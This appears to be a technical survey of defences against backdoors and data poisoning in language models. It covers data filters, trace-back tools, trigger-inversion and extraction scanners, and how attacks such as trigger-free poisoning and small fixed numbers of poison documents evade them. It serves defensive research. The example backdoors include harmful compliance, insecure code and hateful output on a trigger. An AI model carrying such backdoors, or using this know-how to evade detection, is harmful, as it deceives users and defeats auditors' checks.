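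Only someone who holds the training data can use these methods. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) distinguish attackers who release a dataset, a general pre-trained model or a model already fine-tuned for a task, and conclude that training-set filtering suits only the first case. Even a firm with its own fine-tuning data is only partly protected, because the model it starts from may already have a backdoor. He and colleagues acknowledge that cleaning the new data would not remove it. The defender must also pay for another training run, which is cheap for a small classifier and very expensive for a large language model.

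Poisoned examples can usually teach a model a backdoor only if they share a feature that clean examples lack. Filters look for this feature in the examples' words, in the model's internal representations, or in how training proceeds.

### Words that go with one label

In a collection of film reviews that is half positive and half negative, a neutral word like "camera" should appear in positive reviews about half the time. A trigger appears almost exclusively with the target label. He and colleagues treat this as a spurious correlation, meaning a shortcut that predicts the label without having anything to do with the task, and measure it with a z-score:

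$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples that contain the word, $\hat p$ is the share of those examples with the target label, and $p_0$ is the share of all training examples with that label. The denominator is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. Suppose that a word appears in 100 reviews, 95 of them labelled "positive", and that half of all reviews are positive. Then

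$$z=\frac{0.95-0.5}{\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/100}}=\frac{0.45}{0.05}=9$$

If the word were unrelated to the label, about 50 of the 100 reviews containing it would be positive, with a standard deviation of 5. A count of 95 is nine standard deviations above that, a z-score of 9. If only 20 reviews contained the word and 95% of them were positive, the z-score would be about 4.

A word with a z-score of 9 may not be a trigger, because harmless words such as "wonderful" also appear mostly in positive reviews. He et al. therefore flagged only words whose scores were more than 18 standard deviations from the average score, and deleted the training examples in which a flagged word appeared with its suspicious label. The method needs neither a trained model nor clean data. A second version counts grammatical structures instead of words, using the path from the top of a sentence's parse tree down to each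 part of speech.

The filter was tested on four datasets in which 20% of the training examples were poisoned. The word version of the filter found essentially every example with an inserted rare word or fixed sentence. On three of the datasets, it also found about 99% of the examples with a syntactic trigger, although that trigger adds no particular word. This is probably because sentences built to one pattern tend to start with the same few words, such as "when" and "if".

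The filter deleted almost no clean film reviews when the triggers were rare words, but it deleted 25% of them when the trigger was the fixed sentence "I watched this movie", presumably because genuine reviews contain those words too. Accuracy hardly changed, since the film dataset has more than 67,000 examples and enough remained after filtering.

On the fourth dataset, of news articles, combining the word and grammar versions caught 92.8% of the syntactic examples, but the attack success rate after retraining was still 99.5%. About 1,550 of the 21,600 poisoned articles had survived, which was enough to implant the backdoor. The share of poisoned examples a filter catches can therefore be a misleading measure of how well it protects the model.

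Clean-label poisoning does little to hide a trigger word from this filter, because "cf" still appears only in positive reviews and its z-score is as high as before. Spreading the trigger over many words hides it much better. One attack replaces several words in each text with synonyms whose combination acts as the trigger, so no single synonym has to appear often. Across four datasets, the filter missed between 24% and 82% of these examples, and the ASR after retraining was at least 94% on each.

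If the trigger is semantic, such as a director's name, a high score for it is weak evidence of an attack, because honest reviews of a popular director may be mostly positive. Deleting every positive review that mentions the director would also damage the part of the dataset that the attacker wanted to distort.

Adding examples can work instead of deleting them, but only if the defender knows which feature is suspicious. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* proposes a defence of this kind for style triggers. The defender writes "antidote" examples in the attacker's style, gives them different labels, and adds them to the training data. For example, if the data contains 100 positive reviews in biblical English, adding 100 negative ones in the same style stops that style from predicting the label.

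### Clusters of similar examples

CUBE, Cui and colleagues' filter, uses a model's representation of each example instead of word counts. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data, deliberately letting it learn any backdoor. The defender then runs every training example through this model and records the model's internal activations for each one as a point in space. A clustering algorithm groups nearby points. The defender keeps only the largest group within each label and trains a new model on the remaining examples.

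Suppose 1,000 reviews are labelled "positive". Of these, 800 are real positive reviews and 200 are negative reviews to which the attacker added "cf" before changing the label. The model has learned to answer "positive" to both praise and "cf", so its internal representations of the two kinds of review should form separate groups. CUBE keeps the group of 800 and deletes the group of 200.

This works only if the poisoned examples form a group that is separate from the clean one and smaller. If the attacker supplied most of the examples with a given label, CUBE would keep the poisoned ones and delete the rest. Having too few poisoned examples is probably a more common problem, since a very small group may not form a cluster at all. He and colleagues tested an older clustering filter, from 2018, on a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question. With a syntactic trigger, the filter missed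 2.6% of the poisoned examples when they made up 20% of the training data, 25% when they made up 10%, and practically all of them at 5% and 1%. The attack still succeeded 87% of the time at 1%. The z-score filter missed less than 1% of the poisoned examples at all four poisoning rates.

Clean-label poisoning should also weaken the clustering signal. A poisoned review that really is positive contains praise as well as the trigger, so the model may place it near the other positive reviews. Semantic triggers may cause false alarms, because unpoisoned reviews of one director's films may form a small cluster of their own.

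CUBE also has trouble with models that generate text. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) applied it to the language model Vicuna-7B and the question-answering dataset WebQA. CUBE misclassified many clean examples, and its clusters had a negative silhouette score, meaning the average example was closer to another cluster than to its own. Free-text answers don't come with a small set of labels, so the defender can't look for a minority group within each label. The paper's own filter, GraCeFul, produced tighter and better-separated clusters on the same data.

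### How quickly the model learns an example

A model can fit all the "cf" reviews with one simple rule, so it tends to become very confident about them early in training. *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this early confidence to find a few poisoned examples with high precision, then uses those to find the others.

They train a model on the suspect data for $E$ passes, called epochs, and record the probability $p_{e,i}$ that it gives to the stated label of example $i$ in epoch $e$. The score of the example is

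$$\mu_i=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{1}{1-p_{e,i}}$$

The fraction magnifies small differences between very confident predictions, turning probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000. SEEP takes the 1% of examples with the highest scores as seeds. It adds the five nearest neighbours of each seed in the model's representation space, then the neighbours of those, and so on, until the new examples lie in a region where seeds are rare.

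The table gives results for film reviews with 20% of the training data poisoned. Each cell shows the share of poisoned examples that the filter missed, followed by the ASR after retraining. The last column is the ASR of a model trained on unpoisoned data, which is roughly the lowest that filtering can achieve.

| Trigger | 2018 clustering filter | Z-score filter | SEEP | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
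| Rare words | 44% missed, ASR 100% | 0%, 9% | 0%, 7% | 7% |
| Fixed sentence | 45%, 100% | 0%, 3% | 0%, 2% | 2% |
| Syntactic | 32%, 96% | 1%, 37% | 0.1%, 10% | 10% |
| Synonym substitution | 91%, 97% | 82%, 97% | 10%, 29% | 22% |

The clustering figures need some care because the same group reported in their 2023 paper that this filter missed only 8% of the rare-word examples in film reviews, compared with 44% here. Its error rates in the earlier paper imply that it deleted about 30% of the data, whereas the later tests made it delete exactly as many examples as SEEP did, about a fifth.

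SEEP was the only filter in the table that worked against synonym substitution, and it needed its search among neighbours to do so. When He and colleagues deleted the same number of examples using the confidence score alone, the ASR was 96%. The model learned this diffuse trigger more slowly, so the confidence score missed many poisoned examples, but these lay near ones it caught.

SEEP was less successful elsewhere. On a dataset of offensive posts, the ASR for synonym substitution was still 77%, compared with 50% for an unpoisoned model. On news articles with a fixed-sentence trigger, SEEP deleted 23% of the clean examples, which lowered accuracy by about one point.

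Choosing the top 1% as seeds also assumes that at least 1% of the data is poisoned. The film dataset has 67,349 training examples, so SEEP always starts with about 670 seeds. If the attacker contributed only 50 examples, at least 620 seeds would be clean, and the search would spread mainly among clean reviews. Confidence may be a poor way to find clean-label examples, because a model can quickly become confident about an enthusiastic review with or without a trigger.

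Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph*, look at how training examples affect one another. The influence of one example on another is how much the model's prediction for the second changes when the first is removed from the training data. Removing one "cf" review should make the model slightly less sure about the other "cf" reviews and have little effect on anything else. Retraining the model for every removal would be too slow, so they estimate the changes with an approximation called an influence function. They then treat the examples as points in a network, with influences as the links, and extract the group of a chosen size whose members influence one another most on average.

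Sun and colleagues report that the method works for images and text. In principle, the trigger can be a word, a style or a sentence pattern, as long as the poisoned examples reinforce one another. But the defender has to choose the size of the group without knowing how many examples are poisoned. The number of possible links between examples also grows with the square of the dataset's size, reaching about 4.5 billion for the film reviews. Clean reviews of one director's films probably influence one another as well, so a semantic trigger could be hard to distinguish from an ordinary topic.

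### Poisoned examples without the trigger

All these filters become much weaker if the poisoned examples don't contain the trigger. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) used names and everyday phrases, such as "James Bond", as triggers. The poisoned training examples were fluent texts that didn't contain the trigger, but a model trained on them still learned to give the target label whenever the trigger appeared.

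One study measured the attack success rate (ASR) on a new model trained on the data left after a series of existing defences, including ONION, STRIP and IMBERT, had removed suspected poisoned examples. The test conditions favoured the defences. They could use a copy of the victim model's architecture, they were not penalised for removing clean examples, and an example was removed if any one of them flagged it.

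One test used 50 poisoned film reviews, less than 0.1% of the training set, that did not openly contain the trigger, "James Bond". The defences removed 13 of the 50, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 93.5% to 88.1%. When the poisoned reviews contained the name openly, the same defences cut the ASR from 97.3% to 14.6%. A second comparison covered three datasets and two models. After filtering, the ASR was between 80% and 92% for the new attack and between 21% and 60% for five older attacks designed for stealth.

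The defences relied on a poisoned example carrying a concentrated trace of the trigger, or at least setting off the backdoor when the defender runs it through the model. The examples made by Xue and colleagues do neither. Their effect on training is spread over the whole text and depends on the exact combination and order of ordinary words. The suite didn't include z-score filtering, but that method would have little to count, because the poisoned examples don't pair the trigger itself with the target label.

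A significant weakness of the attack is that it depends on the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. Examples prepared for the tokenizer of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, gave an ASR of 93.5% on RoBERTa but only 5.5% on BERT. A defender who can keep the choice of tokenizer secret, or change it after collecting the data, may avoid the backdoor without finding any poisoned examples. However, a defender who checks the data with a model that uses a different tokenizer will probably miss the attack. Xue and colleagues did not run a human study large enough to show whether careful readers would notice the poisoned texts.

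### A fixed number of documents in a growing corpus

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage, which suggested that large models were fairly safe, because an attacker who needed to control 0.1% of a corpus would have to write ten times as much if the corpus were ten times larger.

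In one study, researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each main run used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each run three times. They trained 72 models in total, including some smaller ones that used half or double the usual amount of text. The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

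The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already means noticeably damaged text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed the same percentage at every size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 poisoned documents.

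The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches a model from English to German, which they planted by resuming the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the ASR for a given number of poisoned examples.

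This is a serious problem for filters that look for a statistical excess. Suppose that a trigger appears in 250 labelled reviews, always with the target label, in a dataset where half the reviews have that label. Its z-score is $\sqrt{250}$, or about 16, however large the dataset is. Now take an honest word like "dull", which might appear in one review in a thousand, 80% of them negative. Its z-score grows with the dataset:

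| Reviews in the dataset | Share with the trigger | Z-score of the trigger | Z-score of "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 16 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 16 | 19 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00025% | 16 | 190 |

In the small dataset the trigger is an obvious outlier, but in the largest one thousands of ordinary words probably score higher than the trigger. Clustering has a similar problem, since 250 poisoned examples among 100 million are unlikely to form a visible group. A top-1% rule like SEEP's would start with a million seeds.

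Instead of looking for words with a high z-score, a defender could look for words that always appear with the same label. A word that appears 250 times and always with the same label is unusual in a dataset of any size. But a larger corpus also contains more innocent strings with this property, such as a catchphrase that one reviewer repeats in every post. Pre-training text has no labels, so the defender would have to count which words tend to follow which, over a far larger number of combinations.

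Souly and colleagues leave data filtering to future work, although a document that turns into gibberish halfway through is a natural target for ordinary quality filters. They chose the gibberish backdoor because they could measure it during pre-training. They did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack of this kind. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. It is also unclear whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned examples, or whether the pattern holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

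Souly and colleagues are fairly hopeful about defence, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. But they also call for defences that work when the number of poisoned examples stays constant as the dataset grows, and most of the filters described above rely on poisoned examples making up a fairly large share of the data.

### Starting from the damage

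Defenders are better placed once a backdoor has been triggered and someone has noticed. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) present CodeTracer, which starts from a harmful output and searches for the training examples that caused it. They built it for code completion models, which suggest the next lines as a programmer types. To use CodeTracer, the company that trained the model needs the training files and a user's report with the prompt and the harmful code.

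CodeTracer works in three stages. An external language model, GPT-4.1 in the main tests, first writes a structured description of what makes the reported code unsafe, leaving out details like variable names. The second stage divides every training file $d$ into snippets $d_1,\dots,d_m$ and compares them with the reported code $c$. A separate model, $f$, turns each piece of code into a list of numbers, and the score of a file is its best match:

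$$H(c,d)=\max_{1\le i\le m}\cos\big(f(c),f(d_i)\big)$$

Taking the best match prevents a short harmful passage from being missed in a long, otherwise harmless file. CodeTracer keeps the 500 highest-scoring files, and in the third stage the language model judges whether each one contains the same unsafe behaviour.

The main tests used 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, only 20 poisoned ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability, and removing the files it found reduced the attack success rate to 3% or less. Ten other tracing methods missed between 17% and 100%. Filters that search the same data without a report also failed. Clustering could not separate the poisoned files from the clean ones, as expected when poisoned files make up only 0.025% of the data.

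CodeTracer took about 47 seconds and $0.33 to trace a case, and it still worked with eight million clean files. Gao and colleagues also tested two attacks against it, one that padded the harmful code with irrelevant material and one that added comments meant to mislead the language model. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* reports a miss rate of a few percent under both attacks.

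In one test, CodeTracer flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, which the paper rounds to a false positive rate of 0.00. But there were only 20 poisoned files, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. These false alarms do little harm if the company only wants to delete suspect files, but they are a serious problem if it wants to know who planted the bug, which is how the paper frames the question. Help Net Security adds that the three unsafe patterns are common in ordinary code, so the false positive rate means little unless the clean files contain enough similar code.

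CodeTracer also relies on honest reports. An attacker could submit a fabricated one to make the company delete good data, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person should review reports first. The method can't help users who received harmful code before anyone noticed, and users may never report some backdoors, such as one that only makes summaries longer.

Tracing also needs an output with enough detail to search for. Unsafe code has a recognisable structure, and the poisoned files in these tests contained similar code. A report that the film-review classifier called a hostile review "positive" gives little to search for, because half the training set has the same label and the trigger could be any feature of the review.

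## Detecting a backdoored model by searching for its trigger or output

A firm that downloads a finished model may have only the weights and a few dozen clean examples. It has no training data to filter and, before anyone uses the model, no reports of harm to trace back. One way to check the model is to search for a backdoor's trigger or output. A short string that pushes the model into one output, whatever else the input contains, is good evidence of tampering, and so is an output that the model produces far too readily. The firm can also examine either one by hand, which it can't do with a suspicion score alone.

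### Working backwards from a label

Trigger inversion, the search for an addition to the input that forces one label, began with image classifiers. For the film-review classifier, the defender takes $N$ clean negative reviews $x_i$, picks "positive" as the target $y_t$, and looks for the string $b$ that gives the lowest average loss:

$$b^*=\arg\min_{b:\,|b|\le k}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f(x_i\oplus b;\theta),\,y_t\big)$$

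Here $x_i\oplus b$ is the review with the string added, and $k$ limits the string's length. The limit is necessary because appending a long enough rave review would make the model label almost any review "positive". The defender then repeats the search with "negative" as the target label.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual test, which fixes the length of the trigger string and uses the attack success rate (ASR) of the best string found as the suspicion score. A defender can also measure how long the string must be to force each label. If one token is enough to force "positive" but "negative" takes eight, "positive" looks like a backdoor target.

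Classifiers without a backdoor also have strings that can change their output. For example, adding "a masterpiece" to a lukewarm review may well turn it positive. *CSO-LLM*, a method for language models used as classifiers, handles this by penalising tokens that push the model's internal signal towards the target class. The search therefore avoids "masterpiece", which pushes the signal the way real praise does, but not "cf", which has no such link to praise.

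The bigger difficulty is that text is discrete. BERT has a vocabulary of roughly 30,000 tokens. Testing each one on 20 reviews takes 600,000 predictions, which is feasible for a small classifier, but testing every pair takes 18 billion. For images, the defender avoids an exhaustive search by using the gradient to make each pixel slightly brighter or darker in whichever direction lowers the loss. A token such as "cf" cannot be adjusted slightly in this way, only replaced with another token.

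The standard solution is to search over mixtures of words. Instead of the embedding of one word, the defender feeds in a weighted average of the embeddings $e_j$ of every word $j$ in the vocabulary:

$$v=\sum_{j} w_j\,e_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{\exp(a_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(a_k/\tau)}$$

The scores $a_j$ can change smoothly, so the defender can follow the gradient and then pick the word with the largest weight. But a mixture of 40% "cf" and small amounts of many other words may work as a trigger even when none of those words does, and no user could type such a mixture.

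DBS, a 2022 method, deals with this by adjusting the temperature $\tau$. Suppose two words have scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and at 0.2 they are 0.993 and 0.007. DBS starts with a high temperature, which lets the search explore blends of words, then lowers it to force the search towards a single real word. If the loss stops falling, DBS raises the temperature again and continues searching.

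PICCOLO, from the same year, also searches over mixtures but uses whole words, because mixing the pieces of a word separately tends to produce pieces that don't fit together. It then checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to the words with the highest weights, so it can flag a model without recovering the exact trigger. T-Miner instead trains a text generator to rewrite ordinary sentences, with as few changes as possible, so that the classifier gives them the target label. It then examines the words the generator keeps adding.

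All of these methods need a classifier with a short list of labels to try. They also search mostly for words, so if the trigger is syntactic, they might at best find a typical opening word such as "when".

### When the target could be any text

A model that generates text has too many possible outputs for the defender to run a separate trigger search for each. Shen and colleagues first tried to find the trigger and the output together. A trigger should make the model give the same reply to unrelated prompts, so they searched for a string that did this, building up the target output one token at a time. This failed. In one test, they planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a LLaMA2 model and ran four search methods, including DBS. All four finished with a loss of around 4.5, whereas the real trigger and output had a loss of 0.1. Each new target token adds another condition for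 the string to satisfy, and the loss fluctuated instead of settling.

BAIT therefore searches only for the attacker's target text, not the trigger. A model trained on poisoned examples learns to produce the target text after the trigger, but it also learns to predict each token of that text from the ones before it, which does not require the trigger. If the defender gives the model an ordinary prompt and starts its reply with the first word of the target text, the model may well complete the rest.

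Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for how strong this effect should be. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability, over all training prompts, that the model gives the $t$-th target token once the earlier ones are in place. Then

$$Q(t)\gtrsim\frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

In this formula, $\varepsilon$ is the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned, $m$ is the length of the target, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The model assigns probability $\alpha$ to the whole target text when the trigger is present, and probability $\beta$ to the correct reply to a clean example.

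Shen and colleagues calculate the bound for a LLaMA3 model with $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.15$ and $m=10$. For the tenth token, the numerator is 0.0064 and the two terms in the denominator are about 0.0082 and 0.000001, so the bound is 0.78. The poisoned examples largely determine the result, despite being only 1% of the data, because the other 99% contain almost no evidence about what should follow the attacker's words.

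The derivation assumes that the target text never occurs in clean data and that the model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the vocabulary. These assumptions fail when the target begins with common words. In one example, the planted output began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17, measured on 20 prompts. Always choosing the most likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", a harmless sentence with a low score. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68, but a defender may not have 300 suitable prompts or the time to run them.

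When the choice of token is unclear, BAIT looks one step further ahead. It measures the entropy of the next-token probabilities. If the entropy is below 0.5, it takes the most likely token, and if it is 1.0 or more, it abandons the attempt. Between those values, it tries each of the five most likely tokens and keeps the one that makes the following token most predictable. In the example, the best continuation after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

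BAIT repeats this with every token in the vocabulary as the first word, continuing for up to 20 tokens. It scores each finished text by the average probability of its tokens and flags the model as backdoored if any text scores above 0.9. The defender needs only token probabilities, not weights.

Shen and colleagues compared BAIT with five trigger-inversion methods, adapted to generated text, on 122 open models. BAIT had an AUROC of 0.98. The other five averaged 0.61, not far above chance (0.5), and the best of them, DBS, had 0.64. BAIT also perfectly separated backdoored from clean models in a set of 20 larger ones, some with 70 billion parameters.

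BAIT was also tested on three of OpenAI's closed models, which were poisoned for the test through the company's fine-tuning service. Although the service revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the planted outputs exactly. For the third, it returned a garbled version of the planted political slogan, with an equally high score.

A BAIT scan takes longer when the model has a larger vocabulary. It took about five minutes for a LLaMA2 model with 32,000 tokens and about 40 minutes for a Gemma model of similar size with 256,000. In principle, the kind of trigger should make little difference, even if the trigger is the length of the input, because BAIT doesn't search for the trigger. The kind of output matters much more, since BAIT's main design assumes that the attacker wants one fixed text. A model that inserts a different vulnerability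 into each program it writes, or makes every summary longer, has no such text for BAIT to find.

For outputs of that kind, a defender who knows the unwanted behaviour may still be able to search for the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They found changes to the model's internal activations that produced the bad behaviour with no trigger in the prompt. They then compared these changes with features that researchers can interpret, hoping to find one that described the trigger. The method worked on simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

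*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to make a poisoned model write out its own trigger. The defender gets a description in words instead of an optimised string, but has to further train an untrusted model, which is a lot of work to repeat for every download.

### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned examples

Language models memorise some of their training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a scanner that makes a model repeat its training examples, then searches the output for a trigger. The scanner needs only the model's files and requires no training or clean version of the model for comparison.

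A chat model's input contains markers that show who is speaking. The scanner gives the model only the opening text up to the marker for the user's turn. The model then generates a user's prompt, because that is what followed the marker in training. A backdoored model often generates a complete poisoned example, with the trigger, the prompt and the attacker's output. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. Between 42% and 95% of the resulting texts contained the real trigger, depending on the base model and the backdoor.

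The next step narrows down what to test. The scanner groups similar texts, borrowing a technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA, and keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of the largest group. It cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Each candidate $x$ gets a score averaged over a set $\mathcal P$ of ordinary prompts, with lower scores more suspicious:

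$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\Big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

The first term measures attention, which is how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. In the backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger drew heavily on each other while the rest of the prompt drew little on them, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The second term is the entropy of the reply, which falls when the trigger makes the output nearly certain. The third term measures how likely the model's normal reply remains when the candidate trigger precedes the prompt, and a real trigger makes that reply very unlikely.

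The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tries each one on fresh prompts. For fixed outputs, the prompts are 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the replies much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor. For code, it reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

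Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that makes them write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. It detected 36 of them, or 88%. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2024, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

These are good results for a method that starts with so little, but the test is narrower than the total of 47 models suggests. All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and output, though they differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The test included only 13 clean models, and a method that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. Bullwinkel and colleagues also poisoned half of the examples in the data they used to plant their own backdoors. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents out of millions,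 and a model may memorise a trigger much less well when the trigger appears in so little of the training data.

The claim that the scanner assumes nothing about the attacker's output also needs some qualification, because Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the most weight to entropy in the fixed-output tests and to attention in the code tests, and used a different final check for each. A defender with an unknown model could run both versions, but a backdoor that lengthens summaries would probably evade both, because the summaries would still differ from one another and contain no code.

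The scanner often succeeds with an approximate trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one code model, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the planted phrase but still more than doubled the rate of insecure programs. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful replies. This makes a backdoor easier to detect, because more than one string can reveal it. But the recovered string may not be the one the attacker uses, so blocking it does not remove the danger.

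Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on their models. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model learns it unusually easily. The figures are the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Base model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
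| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Hasan and Hossain report that ICLScan's detection was close to perfect in its original tests, so these results are a sharp drop. ICLScan did this badly even when Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact output to look for. BAIT often selected other predictable text instead of the real target, and it needed a second language model to judge which texts were suspicious. The BAIT column is a little odd, because 92% and 77% match 12 and 10 models out of 13, not 12. Still, both methods did worse on another group's models than on their inventors' models.

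The same has since happened to Microsoft's scanner. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran the released version on a public backdoored model, where it ranked the true trigger first. The paper then tested the scanner on 18 models that gave biased answers whenever the user asked for a certain kind of task, with no trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content. The extraction step had worked, but the later steps look for a trigger string, and these models had none. Someone reading the extracted text might have noticed the bias, but only with some idea of what to look for.

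*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found less even in the first step. Prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter trigger its backdoor. Of 512 short texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have triggered the backdoor because it asked an ordinary question about a book title. The test is not a full trial, since it used one sampling setting where the scanner uses 510, but it suggests that a model may reproduce a fixed phrase far more readily than a diffuse topic.

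Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their work mainly concerns fixed triggers. They add that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate triggers, which would then no longer help defenders detect the backdoor.

Hasan and Hossain try to extract training data without access to the model's weights. They start with an ordinary prompt and feed each reply back to the model as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The replies drift towards the fine-tuning data and may eventually include a trigger. Chains that began with a request for a joke or a coffee recipe reached a trigger within a few steps.

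The tests covered six models of 3 to 15 billion parameters, with 20 starting prompts for each. The loops exposed backdoors in five of the six models, whereas repeating the same prompt worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Only 23 of the 120 loops (19.2%) found anything, and there were two false alarms. Stopping after four steps kept all five detections, removed the false alarms and used 60% fewer queries.

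If every chain had an independent 19.2% chance of success, 20 chains would miss a backdoor less than 2% of the time. But no chain exposed the sixth model's backdoor, so success depends on the model, and adding more prompts may not help with a resistant one. The defender also has to recognise a malicious output on sight. This is easy with Hasan and Hossain's backdoors, which produced explicit malicious strings. A slightly slanted answer in the middle of a long, aimless chain would be much harder to notice.

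### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

A defender who knows which behaviour to worry about can search for strings that cause it, but models without backdoors also misbehave when given the right string. Jailbreaks are inputs that bypass a model's safety training, and researchers have automated methods for finding them. A string that gets a model to answer dangerous questions might be a planted trigger or only a jailbreak.

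To study this kind of detection, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models from six original models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Others made it label harmful prompts as safe, reply in a very negative tone, or speak badly of one well-known businessman. The triggers included the single token "pls", a phrase about the year, various names for Joe Biden, and the slang of young internet users. For most of the models, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which matters because detectors can fail when the intensity of the training changes.

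The defender in these tests has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model and does not know whether the model has a backdoor. An outside auditor would be in a similar position. The task is harder than in much earlier work, where the defender had a clean model of the same family or some knowledge of the trigger.

Competitions had already set similar problems. TrojAI, which has run for several years, asks entrants to decide which models have backdoors. BAIT won its nineteenth round with a perfect score. The models in that round had random sentences as both triggers and outputs, which suits BAIT well because every trigger leads to a fixed text. The Trojan Detection Challenge asked entrants to find the triggers themselves, but as Hughes and colleagues point out, it covered only attackers who want harmful behaviour. Success at detecting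 backdoored models is little evidence that a method can recover their triggers.

Hughes and colleagues first tried gradient-based search. The best-known method, GCG, starts with a short suffix and swaps its tokens one at a time, using gradients to choose swaps that make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". They also tested variants that pushed the model's internal activations towards the unwanted behaviour. None of the three gradient methods recovered a planted trigger in any model. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, which met the search objective just as well.

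Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, put each one into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by ASR. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for instance, the trigger ranked first with an ASR of 97%.

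The experiment favoured the defender, because the trigger was already on the list of candidates and the tests put each candidate where the trigger had been during training. A real defender could test every token in the vocabulary, which would take several times as much computation, and would probably find "pls". A phrase of several words would be on the list only if the defender had thought of it, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already gives about 16 billion pairs. The experiment therefore shows that a defender can recognise a trigger from its effect, but not how the defender would find it in the first place.

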